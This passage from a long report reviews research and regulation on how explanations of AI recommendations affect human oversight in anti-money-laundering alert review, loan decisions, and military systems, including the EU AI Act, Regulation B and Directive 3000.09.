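| The choir note is missing | The investigator has to decide to open the customer file | The line about missing evidence prompts a search, but the sentence citing K2 makes it look as if the file has been checked |
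| The text gives the wrong total | There is no text to check | Opening T1 shows the right total, and the checking program should already have caught the error |
| The customer's age influenced the result | Visible only if age is among the three inputs shown | Not visible, though removing the cited items might show that they were not decisive |

The second screen is better for an investigator who opens the citations. Its last line is the most useful because it identifies a fact that could settle the case. The sentence about K2 is the most dangerous because it would pass every automatic check, since the cited form exists and contains no reason for the payments. The checks compare the draft with the evidence the model received, so they can't find evidence that the search missed.

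An investigator who reads only the text could easily escalate this case. Given the feature scores as well, the same investigator might still escalate it, but would then have to write down the reason, and might notice while writing that nobody had established what the money was for.

### Studies with investigators and other users

*Enhancing Decision-Making in Anti-Money Laundering with Explainable AI (XAI) Visualization* (Nguyen, 2025), a Utrecht University thesis, tested a visual tool with ten participants and synthetic data. The participants had to write labelling functions, short rules that mark transactions as suspicious or not. For example, a rule might flag any account that passes on most of its money within a day. Combining many imperfect rules can spare investigators from labelling training data by hand.

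One group wrote the rules with help from a language model, and a control group wrote them without it. The group with AI help finished sooner and gave the tool a higher average usability score. Participants who were unsure how to write a rule wanted a clearer account of the AI's reasoning, and some found its rules too simple once they understood the task. Because the study compared having AI help with not having it, it did not isolate the effect of an explanation. Writing rules is also a different job from judging alerts, and ten people are too few to establish much about either.

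Other research has asked bank staff for their opinions. *Do Your Laundry Somewhere Else!* (2019), a thesis that developed a detection model for the Dutch bank Volksbank, found that expert reviewers preferred SHAP explanations to LIME. Gerlings and Constantiou's interviews reveal more about how advice might influence an investigation. When the bank displayed risk levels, one investigator who had never looked closely at the scores said the high, medium or low label "influences me quite a bit". Another thought a low score might bias people towards closing an alert. A coordinator worried that investigators would waste time puzzling over an unexplained high score.

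Gerlings and Constantiou suggest hiding the score or adding an explanation such as LIME. Hiding the score seems safer until someone tests the explanations on investigators, because payment fraud analysts felt more confident with LIME but did not make better decisions.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration*, from the Singapore bank OCBC, provides the most substantial evidence from live work. The bank's system gives a language model a customer's ten largest SHAP values, and the model writes a list of red flags. In a month of live use, three full-time analysts confirmed 89% of the system's alerts as money mules, compared with 61% under the old rules. Monthly alerts also rose from 211 to 302, so confirmed cases roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269.

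That result is impressive for the whole system, but it doesn't show whether the written narratives helped. The bank replaced the detector and added the narratives at the same time, and no comparison group saw the new alerts without narratives. The analysts who confirmed the cases had also read the narratives, so if a persuasive narrative led them to confirm an innocent customer as a mule, the success rate would go up.

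Missed cases are even harder to count. The model scored 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and analysts could investigate only about 100 of them. The paper estimates that the model finds 82% of mules, but that figure covers only customers whose cases somebody had reviewed.

The bank checked the narratives for accuracy on 20 alerts, using independent evaluators who did not know which model had written each narrative. The model it chose scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy and 2.9 for completeness. Common errors across the three models tested included exaggerating SHAP values, occasionally tenfold, and misreading the ratio of incoming to outgoing money. All 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules, so the test could not measure how misleading a narrative might be about an innocent customer. The model's instructions also include a request for red flags but none for an innocent explanation.

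One published narrative seems to contain a serious mistake. It describes the "entity" as over 32 years old and suggests that someone may be using long-established accounts for crime. The detector's most influential input is the customer's age, so the model probably wrote about that age as if it were the account's. The analyst confirmed the alert, perhaps for good reasons elsewhere in the file. But the mistaken sentence sounds insightful, and the error would be hard to spot without the original list of inputs.

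### Measured gains and claimed gains

Naik and colleagues asked six experienced investigators at a financial technology company to rate reports drafted by their system. The investigators rated the system's efficiency 3.06 out of 5 on average, which the researchers converted to a percentage and described as a time saving of about 61%. Nobody timed the work, and on that conversion even the lowest possible rating would be a saving of 20%. The "100%" for detecting unusual locations is likewise an average rating of 5 out of 5, and does not mean that the system found every case.

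Other figures come from companies with a reason to present them favourably. *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026) reports the Omaha bank's statement that AI agents halve the time needed to research alerts. *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI-Driven AML Systems* (Diaz, Alsadoon and colleagues, 2025) repeats a reported 60% reduction in manual work at IDB Bank in New York after it installed software from the vendor NICE Actimize.

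| Reported gain | Basis | Were decisions checked independently? |
|---|---|---|
| OCBC: 89% of alerts confirmed, up from 61% | Live alerts before and after a new system | No, the analysts using it confirmed the cases |
| Naik and colleagues: 61% time saving | Ratings by six investigators | No |
| FNBO: research time halved | The bank's statement | No |
| IDB Bank: 60% less manual work | A figure repeated in a literature review | No |

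These claims could be true, since collecting records from several systems is slow and software should be good at it. But none of the figures separates time saved on collecting evidence from time saved on thinking about it. Diaz and colleagues themselves found few studies of how investigators interact with AI or regain trust in it after it makes a mistake.

### Faster records and unchecked text

The best argument for written rationales is that investigators have to write something anyway. Unlike feature scores, a draft with citations could save typing, remind a tired investigator to record what is missing, and give auditors the same information in the same place every time.

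Drafting with a model saves no time if checking the draft takes as long as writing it. When Naik and colleagues gave raw case data to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, the drafts were reasonable for simple cases. In complicated cases, the drafts contained invented transactions and contacts even when the models were instructed not to add anything, and correcting them took as much time as the drafting had saved. Newer models may invent less, but rarer errors might also be harder to catch, because an investigator who has read 50 sound drafts has less reason to open the citations in the next one. In the loan study, people abandoned right answers after chatting with GPT-4, even though they had far less time to build trust in it than such an investigator would.

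A fluent draft also makes it harder to tell from the record how much work the investigator did. An auditor can often tell from a vague closing comment that an investigator did little. If software writes every comment, a case that someone investigated for an hour and one that someone approved in ten seconds will look equally thorough. A bank could preserve some evidence of the investigator's work by having investigators write their own reason in one sentence before they see the draft, and by logging which items they open.

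Easily generated reports can burden the authorities too. According to The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it with AI-generated suspicious activity*, the regulator Austrac has urged several banks to use AI more carefully. Its deputy chief executive, Katie Miller, said the agency did not want banks to submit large volumes of low-quality reports to avoid penalties. Austrac also runs text-analysis software on the reports it receives, according to its *Updated suspicious matter reporting reference guide*. An error in a machine-written report could therefore pass into another machine's analysis before a person notices it.

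Banks could test rationales properly even without knowing which alerts involved laundering. Experienced investigators could decide a random sample of alerts from the full files, without seeing any AI output, and the bank could compare their decisions with those of colleagues who had the recommendation, with or without its rationale. The sample would have to include alerts the system recommended dismissing so that the bank could check for missed cases. The experts could still be wrong, but the AI's draft would not have influenced them. The bank could also add old cases in which police later seized the money, and plant a few errors in the rationales to measure how many of them investigators catch.

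## Lending decisions: how explanations change overrides

A bank rarely learns whether a customer it reported was laundering money, but a lender does learn whether its borrowers repay. A model predicts the chance that an applicant will default and recommends a decision. A person then follows the recommendation or overrides it. Suppose a $10,000 loan earns the lender $1,500 if the borrower repays and loses $6,000 on average if the borrower defaults. If p is the chance of default, approving the loan is worth:

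$1,500 × (1 − p) − $6,000 × p

This is zero when p is 20%, so a lender who cared only about profit would approve applicants below that risk and decline those above it.

Lenders can judge an override that approves an applicant by whether the borrower repays, but they usually can't judge one that declines an applicant, because they never find out whether that person would have repaid.

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) describes a toolkit of explanation methods. It says a loan officer wants to know why the model recommends approval or denial and how similar customers turned out. For the second question, one of the tools finds past customers with similar profiles and repayment records.

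A refused applicant needs the reasons for the lender's decision, and the law often requires the lender to give them. The model's explanation may not supply those reasons. If the model recommends approval but an officer declines because the applicant's only customer has just gone bankrupt, the explanation covers only the recommendation to approve. "Insufficient income" may be an honest reason to give an applicant, but an officer deciding whether to override the model also needs to know if it counted the job the applicant started last month.

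### Explanations that revealed a penalty for race or gender

Alex Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested whether people want explanations that might reveal discrimination, and what they do after seeing one. Participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender and considered two unemployed borrowers, one rated low-risk by an AI and the other high-risk. They could follow the AI and fund only the low-risk borrower, or override it and treat the two equally. The $10,000 loans were real and interest-free, and a participant's answer could determine who received one.

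The participants were not professional lenders. Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), the registered plan, was to recruit 2,500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and randomly assign half to each of two forms of pay. According to Altiorem's summary of the research, *Preference for explainable AI*, one group received a fixed bonus of $0.50 and the other received $1.00 only if the loan was repaid.

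The plan also varied the explanation and people's access to it:

| What varied | Versions |
|---|---|
| Access to the explanation | Always shown, never shown, or optional |
| Hint about an optional explanation | None, that the AI might use financial factors, or that it might use demographics |
| Content of the explanation | A vague account of how the AI worked, alone, with SHAP values for financial factors, or with SHAP values that also covered race and gender |
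| Difference between the borrowers | Race and gender, or whether a phone number was odd or even |

Some participants also had to choose whether to see the AI's prediction before they could choose an explanation.

When the explanation showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, people were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating the borrowers equally. Altiorem also gives this as a 40.6% increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to 26%. Roughly three-quarters of people still did not override the AI, even though they could see it had penalised a borrower for being non-White or female.

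Those who did override the AI apparently objected to how it reached its recommendation, even if the recommendation was profitable. They don't seem to have doubted its accuracy, since the result held after Chan accounted for participants' own predictions of repayment, which they had been paid to make carefully.

### Avoiding the explanation

In *Explanations on Mute*, a study from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. A bonus that depended on repayment made people more likely to look at the scores, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. That gap in avoidance was about 10 points when participants' attention was drawn to checking the AI for fairness.

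Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. A participant who doesn't know why the AI rated a borrower as high-risk can follow its advice and try for the bonus without feeling responsible for discrimination. The effect weakened when the explanation was framed as purely financial, and the difference between the two pay groups almost disappeared when phone numbers replaced race and gender.

The phone-number version is good evidence for Chan's interpretation. People whose bonus depended on repayment might have had no use for an explanation, since they could already tell from the score which borrower was safer. But that would have been just as true when the borrowers differed only in their phone numbers.

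Wilful ignorance accounts for only a small part of the avoidance. More than half of participants skipped the explanation, and the repayment bonus raised the share who did so by about nine percentage points. Many of the others may have been in a hurry or seen no need for it. The students choosing vehicles also usually skipped the fuller display, though their task involved no discrimination that they might have wanted to ignore.

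In a further part of the experiment, participants could pay one cent to take a dollar from someone who had made a selfish decision. They took an average of 13.3% of earnings from people with the repayment bonus who had accepted a biased recommendation. They took 51% more from those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender mattered.

It is unclear how far this applies to loan officers. A bonus worth thousands of dollars could make them more tempted to avoid explanations, but doing so could be riskier if an auditor can see which ones they opened. A lender could avoid the problem by showing the explanation on every application, though officers might still not read it.

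### Explanations and private information

Chan's second experiment, which left fairness out, tested whether people recognise when an explanation would help them. Participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid and could buy an explanation of the AI's risk rating. They stated the most they would pay, under a method designed to make honesty their best strategy.

The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes an example in which the AI rated a loan high-risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants stated how much they would pay for an explanation of the rating, then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because it could show whether the AI had mistaken a harmless gap for a bad sign. But the amount participants would pay for it fell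 by 25.6%. It rose only when a short tutorial took them through the reasoning, in which case it increased by 23.7%.

People seem to have treated the two pieces of information as substitutes. If they already knew about the gap, why pay to hear about it again? An invented example, using the same profits and losses as before, shows why the explanation can be worth paying for. A model gives an applicant a 30% chance of default, and the lender knows that her employment gap was for study. There are two equally likely reasons for the score:

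| | The model counted the gap against her | The model already knew about the course |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason for the score | The gap, which raised it from 12% to 30% | Her debts |
| Risk given what the lender knows | 12% | 30% |
| Expected result of approving | $600 profit | $750 loss |
| Best decision | Approve | Decline |

Without the explanation, the lender has to average the two possibilities, which gives a risk of 21%. Approving would lose $75 on average, so the lender declines. A lender who has the explanation but doesn't know about the course also declines, because the best estimate is 30% either way. Only a lender with both pieces of information can approve the loan when the gap is the cause. The gap is the cause half the time, and approving then earns $600, so the explanation is worth $300 on average to a lender who knows about the course and nothing to one who doesn't.

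The explanation also prevents double counting. Without it, a lender who knows about the course might take 18 points off a score that already reflects it.

A SHAP value might not be accurate enough for this, because it can understate how far the score would fall without the gap, as it did for the new address in the payment example. A what-if tool that reran the model without the gap would show the 12% directly.

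### Adding expert knowledge for non-experts

Many people in lending experiments have no private information and little idea which facts matter. Dikmen and Burns (2022), in *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI*, gave some non-experts access to expert knowledge while they invested with the help of an AI assistant. The experiment simulated peer-to-peer lending, in which individuals lend to other individuals through a website. Participants with access to the expert knowledge relied less on the assistant when it was wrong and reported less trust in it, but their overall investing performance did not change.

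A thesis by Dikmen, *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 60 participants. Some saw the expert knowledge on a separate display, some within the assistant, and some not at all. The thesis reports better task performance as well as less reliance on wrong advice, so the two accounts disagree on whether people made better investments. Both report less over-reliance, which makes that the safer finding. But it concerns the added expert knowledge and doesn't show that the AI's own explanations helped.

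Explaining a lending recommendation with the AI's predicted outcome can make over-reliance worse. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants, who were not required to have lending experience, accepted 62.0% of wrong recommendations without an explanation and 62.5% with a feature-based one. They accepted 70.9% when the explanation was the predicted outcome. A predicted outcome makes a recommendation seem better supported, but it comes from the same model, so it gives the lender no independent evidence.

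### Field experiments with microloan evaluators

The best evidence on how explanations affect working lenders' decisions comes from two field experiments on microloans. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) had evaluators first judge each loan application on their own, then see an algorithm's recommendation and make a final decision. Evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and only some saw the algorithm's rationale. The evaluators' final decisions were better than those made by evaluators or the algorithm alone.

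According to Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* found that the rationale increased the value of the collaboration when evaluators had rich information and reduced it when they had little. In the convoy experiments, by contrast, a reason helped the people who knew little about the routes. But they could check it against the commander's messages, while an evaluator with little information may have nothing to check a rationale against.

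In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu says showing evaluators the algorithm's rationale did not make them disagree much more often, but made their overrides more selective. They wrongly rejected fewer applicants without approving significantly more who would default. Evaluators were more likely to disagree, and more likely to be right when they did, if the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. The article says loan officers did better when encouraged to question the AI, but the experiment varied what they could see. Lu's answers also don't mention that showing the rationale did harm when information was limited.

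Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, worked with a large Asian microloan company. Human evaluators added nothing to the machine's decisions when they had only a large volume of information or only explanations. When they had both, they significantly reduced the default rate and narrowed the gaps between male and female applicants. They connected newly available facts with others they had overlooked, which sometimes let them correct the machine.

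These results are more relevant to lenders than Chan's because the evaluators were doing real lending work. But the two experiments share two researchers and a very similar design, so they are not fully independent. Their results may also have little bearing on mortgages or large business loans, where officers can spend days on a file.

Su and colleagues (2025) registered a larger trial with bank staff, *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, which was due to finish in September 2026. In it, a random group of loan officers could use an AI assistant trained on the bank's past lending. Comparing them with the other officers can show whether the assistant helps, but it can't isolate the effect of its explanations.

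### Overrides by lenders with private information

Other studies tested whether human judgement improves on a credit model, but did not test explanations. In *Machine plus man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) studied companies that let business customers pay for goods later. A neural network gave each customer a credit score and recommended a credit limit. The researchers randomly gave about half of 428 lenders an on-screen slider for raising or lowering that limit, and told them to use it to apply their expertise and private information.

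The 2019 manuscript *Machine + Man* reports that the share of lending that became overdue fell 13% more for lenders with the slider than for those without it. The gain came mainly from privately owned customers with no social media accounts. The slider made no clear difference for public companies or for private ones that used social media. This fits the example of the employment gap, because a lender's knowledge helped most where the model had the least data and so was least likely to have already used the same facts. An explanation might have helped lenders identify those customers, but the experiment didn't test explanations.

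The slider led to worse payment performance among customers that several lenders were competing for. Lenders may have accepted this deliberately in exchange for more orders, since those with the slider also had a 68% larger increase in orders. The researchers could follow repayment for only two months, and the instructions to use private information may have contributed to the effect along with the slider.

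*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,490 small-business loans approved by 24 loan officers at a Chinese company. The AI used more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. An officer then met the applicant online for about 30 minutes before making the final decision.

| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
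|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Length of credit line | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | 12,109 yuan | 13,153 yuan |

The officers' decisions earned about 9% more profit than the AI's terms would have, but with credit limits 27% higher. On about 43% of the loans, the officers' decisions earned less than the AI's terms would have. The AI's profit is an estimate that assumes borrowers would have been just as likely to default on its terms. That assumption could be wrong in either direction, since a smaller loan is easier to repay and a higher interest rate makes repayment harder.

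Officers added more value when their notes recorded facts that are hard for an AI to collect, such as a family's willingness to support the business or the explanation for a lawsuit. Officers added less when they came from the borrower's home town, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were working at the busiest times. These are correlations, although the company assigned applications to officers at random.

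Explanations might help officers decide what to ask in those meetings. Liu (2022), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, found that a model was much better than loan officers at using financial data, but that officers treated striking figures, such as a large jump in cash flow, as red flags and asked for more information about them. A list of the inputs behind a high score could serve the same purpose, though nobody has shown that it does.

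Human involvement can also make lending worse. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on car loans. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than loans that went through the human process. The two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but the human process did worse on riskier and more complex ones, which a lender might be most inclined to send to a person.

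| Study | Who decided | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chan | Online participants | Explanations, pay and the choice to see an explanation |
| Dikmen and Burns | Non-experts | Expert knowledge added to an AI assistant |
| Wang and colleagues | Microloan evaluators | The algorithm's rationale, with limited or rich information |
| Lu and Zhang | Microloan evaluators | Explanations, with different amounts of information |
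| Costello and colleagues | Trade lenders | Overrides only |
| Chen and colleagues | Loan officers | Overrides only |
| Jansen and colleagues | Car-loan underwriters | Human decisions against an algorithm's |

### Overrides when profit and fairness conflict

Lenders can easily judge overrides that correct factual mistakes by checking whether such loans are repaid, but overrides made because the model treated someone unfairly are harder to judge. Suppose a model gives a woman a 24% chance of default, and an explanation shows that the score would have been 18% if she were a man. With the same profits and losses as before, the model recommends declining her.

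If women with her finances do default 24% of the time, approving her loses $300 on average. If the extra six points come from biased past decisions or poor data and her actual risk is 18%, approving her earns $150 on average. The explanation would look the same in both cases, because it describes the model and not the borrowers. To tell which case applies, the lender would need repayment records for similar men and women, including some applicants whom the model would have declined.

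Even if the difference is real, there is a strong case for approving her. Otherwise she would lose the loan because of how other women had repaid, which she can't change. Most people would accept that a lender should give up some profit to avoid that. In Chan's experiment, the people who overrode the AI gave up expected repayment for the sake of equal treatment, and judging their decisions by profit alone would count every override as a mistake.

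A lender's profit also matters to borrowers, however. A lender that keeps losing money has less to lend, and a borrower who defaults can end up worse off than one who was refused. At the company that Chen and colleagues studied, debt collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates to shame the borrower into paying. If the borrower really is high-risk, an officer who approves the loan out of fairness also exposes the borrower to this treatment.

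Leaving fairness to individual officers creates new unfairness. If a quarter of officers would override the gender penalty and the rest would not, a woman's chance of a loan depends on who opens her file. Discretion also lets officers act on their own preferences, such as favouring people from their home town. Escalating such a penalty is better because the lender can then correct the model for everyone, including applicants whose explanations nobody opened.

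Lu's research page describes a study of a microloan company whose evaluators favoured women, partly from preference and partly from mistaken beliefs about risk. In simulations, removing either source of bias made lending fairer and increased profits. Algorithms trained on the evaluators' past decisions were less biased than the evaluators, even when they were not designed to be fair.

Lenders could record why an officer overrode the model and judge each kind of override by its purpose. Repayment is a reasonable test of an override based on something the officer knew and the model didn't. For an override made for fairness, the lender should check whether officers treated similar applicants alike and how much the decisions cost. An officer whose pay depends only on repayment has little reason to make fairness overrides, and in Chan's experiment such pay also made people less willing to find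 out when one was needed.

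## Legal requirements for explanations and human oversight

Lenders have mostly decided for themselves how much of a model's reasoning to show the officers who review its recommendations. From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will limit that choice for loans to individuals. It will not limit the same choice for systems used by fraud analysts or soldiers.

### Lending, fraud and defence in the EU AI Act

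The Act's main duties concern "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed in Annex III. Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator* reproduces the text that the EU adopted in 2024. Point 5(b) of Annex III covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those that detect financial fraud. Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the Act.

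The credit entry covers natural persons, so it includes a mortgage applicant but not a limited company seeking trade credit. Models that score card payments, and most that monitor for money laundering, probably don't need the fraud exception because they never assess creditworthiness. The exception matters more to a lender that screens loan applications for false identities. If the lender used one model to combine fraud and default risk in a single score, it could hardly claim the exception for the whole model.

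The military exclusion depends on how a system is used. A drone intrusion detector would be outside the Act if only an army used it, but the Act could apply if an airport bought the same software. Even then, the software would not automatically be high-risk.

These categories don't match the evidence on over-reliance. Fraud analysts can accept wrong advice as easily as loan officers can, and a customer who loses a bank account over a false alert may suffer more than one who is refused a small loan.

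The high-risk duties don't apply to lenders yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new date for systems in Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

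### What the operator's screen has to make possible

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the Act's rules on human oversight as they stood on 27 July 2026, with no amendments marked. Providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". The people in charge of oversight must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column gives invented examples for a lender:

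| What the overseer must be able to do | What the lender might provide |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and spot malfunctions | A warning that the model has seen few self-employed applicants |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training on how often officers accept wrong advice |
| Interpret the output correctly | A note that a score of 20 means a 20% chance of default, plus the main inputs |
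| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A way to reject the recommendation on any application |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | A switch that sends all new applications to manual review |

Only the third duty concerns explanations. It requires providers to enable correct interpretation, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". A SHAP list is one such tool, but a provider could plausibly comply with a well-labelled score and good instructions instead.

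The second duty is unusual because, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names. They add that the Act's legislative history doesn't explain why. They also argue that the Act's division of responsibility doesn't match the causes of the bias. The provider has to make awareness possible, but the lender decides how many applications an officer must finish in a day. *EU AI Act human oversight* notes, however, that Article 26(2) makes the lender responsible for overseers' competence, training, authority and support.

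Awareness of automation bias may not change much. In the vehicle experiments, telling students to check the display carefully when their trust was inappropriate did not make them more accurate. A loan officer who passes a quiz on automation bias could still approve every recommendation.

The Act goes further for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, by regulating how people check the output. The organisation using it generally can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border work. No similar rule applies to credit, where a single officer may accept a score.

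### The applicant's right to an explanation

Under Article 86 of the Act, an applicant whom a lender refuses on the basis of a high-risk system's output can ask the lender for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies only if the refusal has a legal or similarly significant effect and the applicant considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

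This explanation comes too late to help the officer, and it covers the officer's decision as well as the model's advice. Before deciding, the officer might need to know that the model relied on last year's income, and the applicant needs to know afterwards whether the officer corrected for that. The right to an explanation applies only to systems on the high-risk list, so a shopper whose payment a fraud analyst declines can't use it.

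In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific, principal reasons or explain how to request them. Saying only that the applicant fell short of the lender's qualifying score is not specific enough.

When a model and a person each make part of a decision, the regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to come from the stage that the applicant failed. For example, an applicant might pass the scoring stage but be declined by an officer because the applicant's employer is closing. The letter must then give the officer's reason rather than the model's feature attributions, which explain only the score.

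When the score itself causes the refusal, the commentary accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. These can give different answers:

| | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 10 |
| Average of those who just passed | 25 | 30 |
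| Average of all applicants | 45 | 33 |
| Shortfall against those who just passed | 5 | 20 |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 25 | 23 |

In this invented case, the main reason is credit history under the first comparison and income under the second, though both comparisons describe the same model accurately. An officer deciding which fact to check would face the same ambiguity.

Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes made in 2026, none of them to the notice rules. The most important, in force since 21 July, removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral policy that disadvantaged a protected group. Lenders still can't penalise someone for being a woman, so the penalty in Chan's experiment would remain illegal in real US lending. But an officer who sees that an apparently neutral input mostly lowers women's scores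 now has a weaker legal reason to report it.

### US guidance on bank models

In the US, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't binding. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law.

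Explanations have a small part in the guidance. When a bank can't readily assess the theory behind a model, its developers and validators may use "interpretability measures" to check whether the model's design is sound. The guidance recommends that people who use a model's output understand its limitations and supplement it with other information, but doesn't specify what their screens should show.

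The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, as well as simple fixed rules. In an anti-money-laundering system like OCBC's, it would cover the statistical detector but not the language model that turns the detector's SHAP values into a narrative, even though the narrative may be what the investigator reads. The agencies still expect banks to choose suitable controls for tools outside the guidance.

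*Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks, also withdrew a 1997 document on examining credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models. It announced that the agencies would soon request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

### Military displays and operator understanding

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its basic rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon's interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by clearly distinguishing their actions from the system's. It must also provide transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and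 off.

Most of this is level 1 of the SAT model, which covers the system's current state and actions. The interface rules don't require the system to show its reasoning, predictions or uncertainty, the additions researchers tested in the vehicle experiments.

Another clause requires "relevant personnel" to be able to understand, audit and explain how a system's technology and data work. Those personnel could be engineers at a test range, so the operator may never receive the explanation.

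The directive also leaves out unarmed vehicles, cyberspace capabilities and systems that aren't weapons, so it would not cover software that chooses a drone for an unarmed search, plans a convoy's route or detects network intrusions. Targeting software is harder to classify. *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

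The text may already have changed. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. In mid-August, *DoW Issuances*, the official list of the renamed Department of War, still showed the January 2023 version. In June, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, worried that a rushed revision might shorten testing or limit operators' ability to exercise judgement.

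British policy puts more emphasis on understanding. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, the current rulebook is the November 2024 version of Joint Service Publication 936, which requires "appropriate human oversight". The broader 2022 policy behind it, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, requires the relevant people to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and designers to explicitly provide ways for them to do so. How much a person needs to know depends on their role. That knowledge may include when not to use the system and how it tends to fail.

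The 2022 policy allows for machine-learning systems that are hard to explain fully, but the ministry must be able to audit either the system or its outputs well enough to satisfy whoever is accountable for it. An operator could therefore meet the standard through training and test results, without seeing a reason for each recommendation.

### Wood's case against relying on explanations

The philosopher Nathan Wood thinks this kind of training matters far more than explanations do. Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that explanations help the people who design and repair military AI but do much less for those who use it in combat.

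Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile, for example, searches for signals from radar stations, and a soldier only needs to know when it will work and when it won't. If a more complex weapon operates without supervision, nobody can read its explanations during the mission. Explanations written beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light the weapon might encounter, so they would be either too long to use or incomplete.

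Wood's argument is more controversial when a person can approve or stop the system. A short explanation may omit the factor that caused a mistake, while one long enough to include it may take too long to read in combat. Explanations may also be misleading. Wood borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which an image classifier produced two almost identical heatmaps, one showing the evidence that a picture was of a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it was of a transverse flute.

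Wood's alternative is to train a handler with each system, as armies do with combat dogs. Handlers can't read a dog's mind, but they know when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist might know more about dogs in general but predict a particular dog's behavior less well than its handler. Wood worries that explanations would make such handlers seem unnecessary. Commanders might assume that anyone with general training could switch between systems, and explainability could become a "check box" for permission to deploy.

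He gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew, he argues, shot down the airliner because of poor teamwork between people and machines, including overconfidence in the ship's combat system, and not because the system was opaque. Kahn and colleagues say the crew made nearly the opposite mistake and rejected the system's correct identification. If they are right, showing the crew the reason for that identification might have helped.

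A good reply to Wood's argument about supervised systems is that familiarity teaches an operator when a system usually fails, but an explanation can show that a particular recommendation depends on something false. A dog, for example, can't tell its handler that it is following an old scent. RoboLeader's reasons were only a few words long, but in the first convoy experiment they helped people catch far more of its wrong recommendations.

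Handlers also have limits that explanations don't share. A software update can change a system's behaviour and make the handler's instincts outdated. An enemy may deliberately create conditions the handler has never seen. Assigning one handler to each system is also hard to reconcile with software such as Maven, which lets far fewer people do the same work.

Wood could answer that the convoy participants had only just learned the task, so the experiment doesn't show that a reason would help someone who had worked with RoboLeader for a year. This is the main uncertainty, and an army could resolve it by testing experienced operators on the same system with and without its reasons. Until then, Wood's conclusion seems too broad for recommendations that an operator has the time and information to check, though it is more convincing for decisions that take seconds.

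Wood's worry about false confidence has some support, since fraud analysts felt more confident with explanations but didn't make better decisions. He gives no example of a military that cut training because a system was explainable, but a clause such as "explainable by relevant personnel" would be easy to satisfy without testing any operators. Wood doesn't oppose explainable AI and accepts that it could improve a well-trained team.

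### Do any of these rules require proof?

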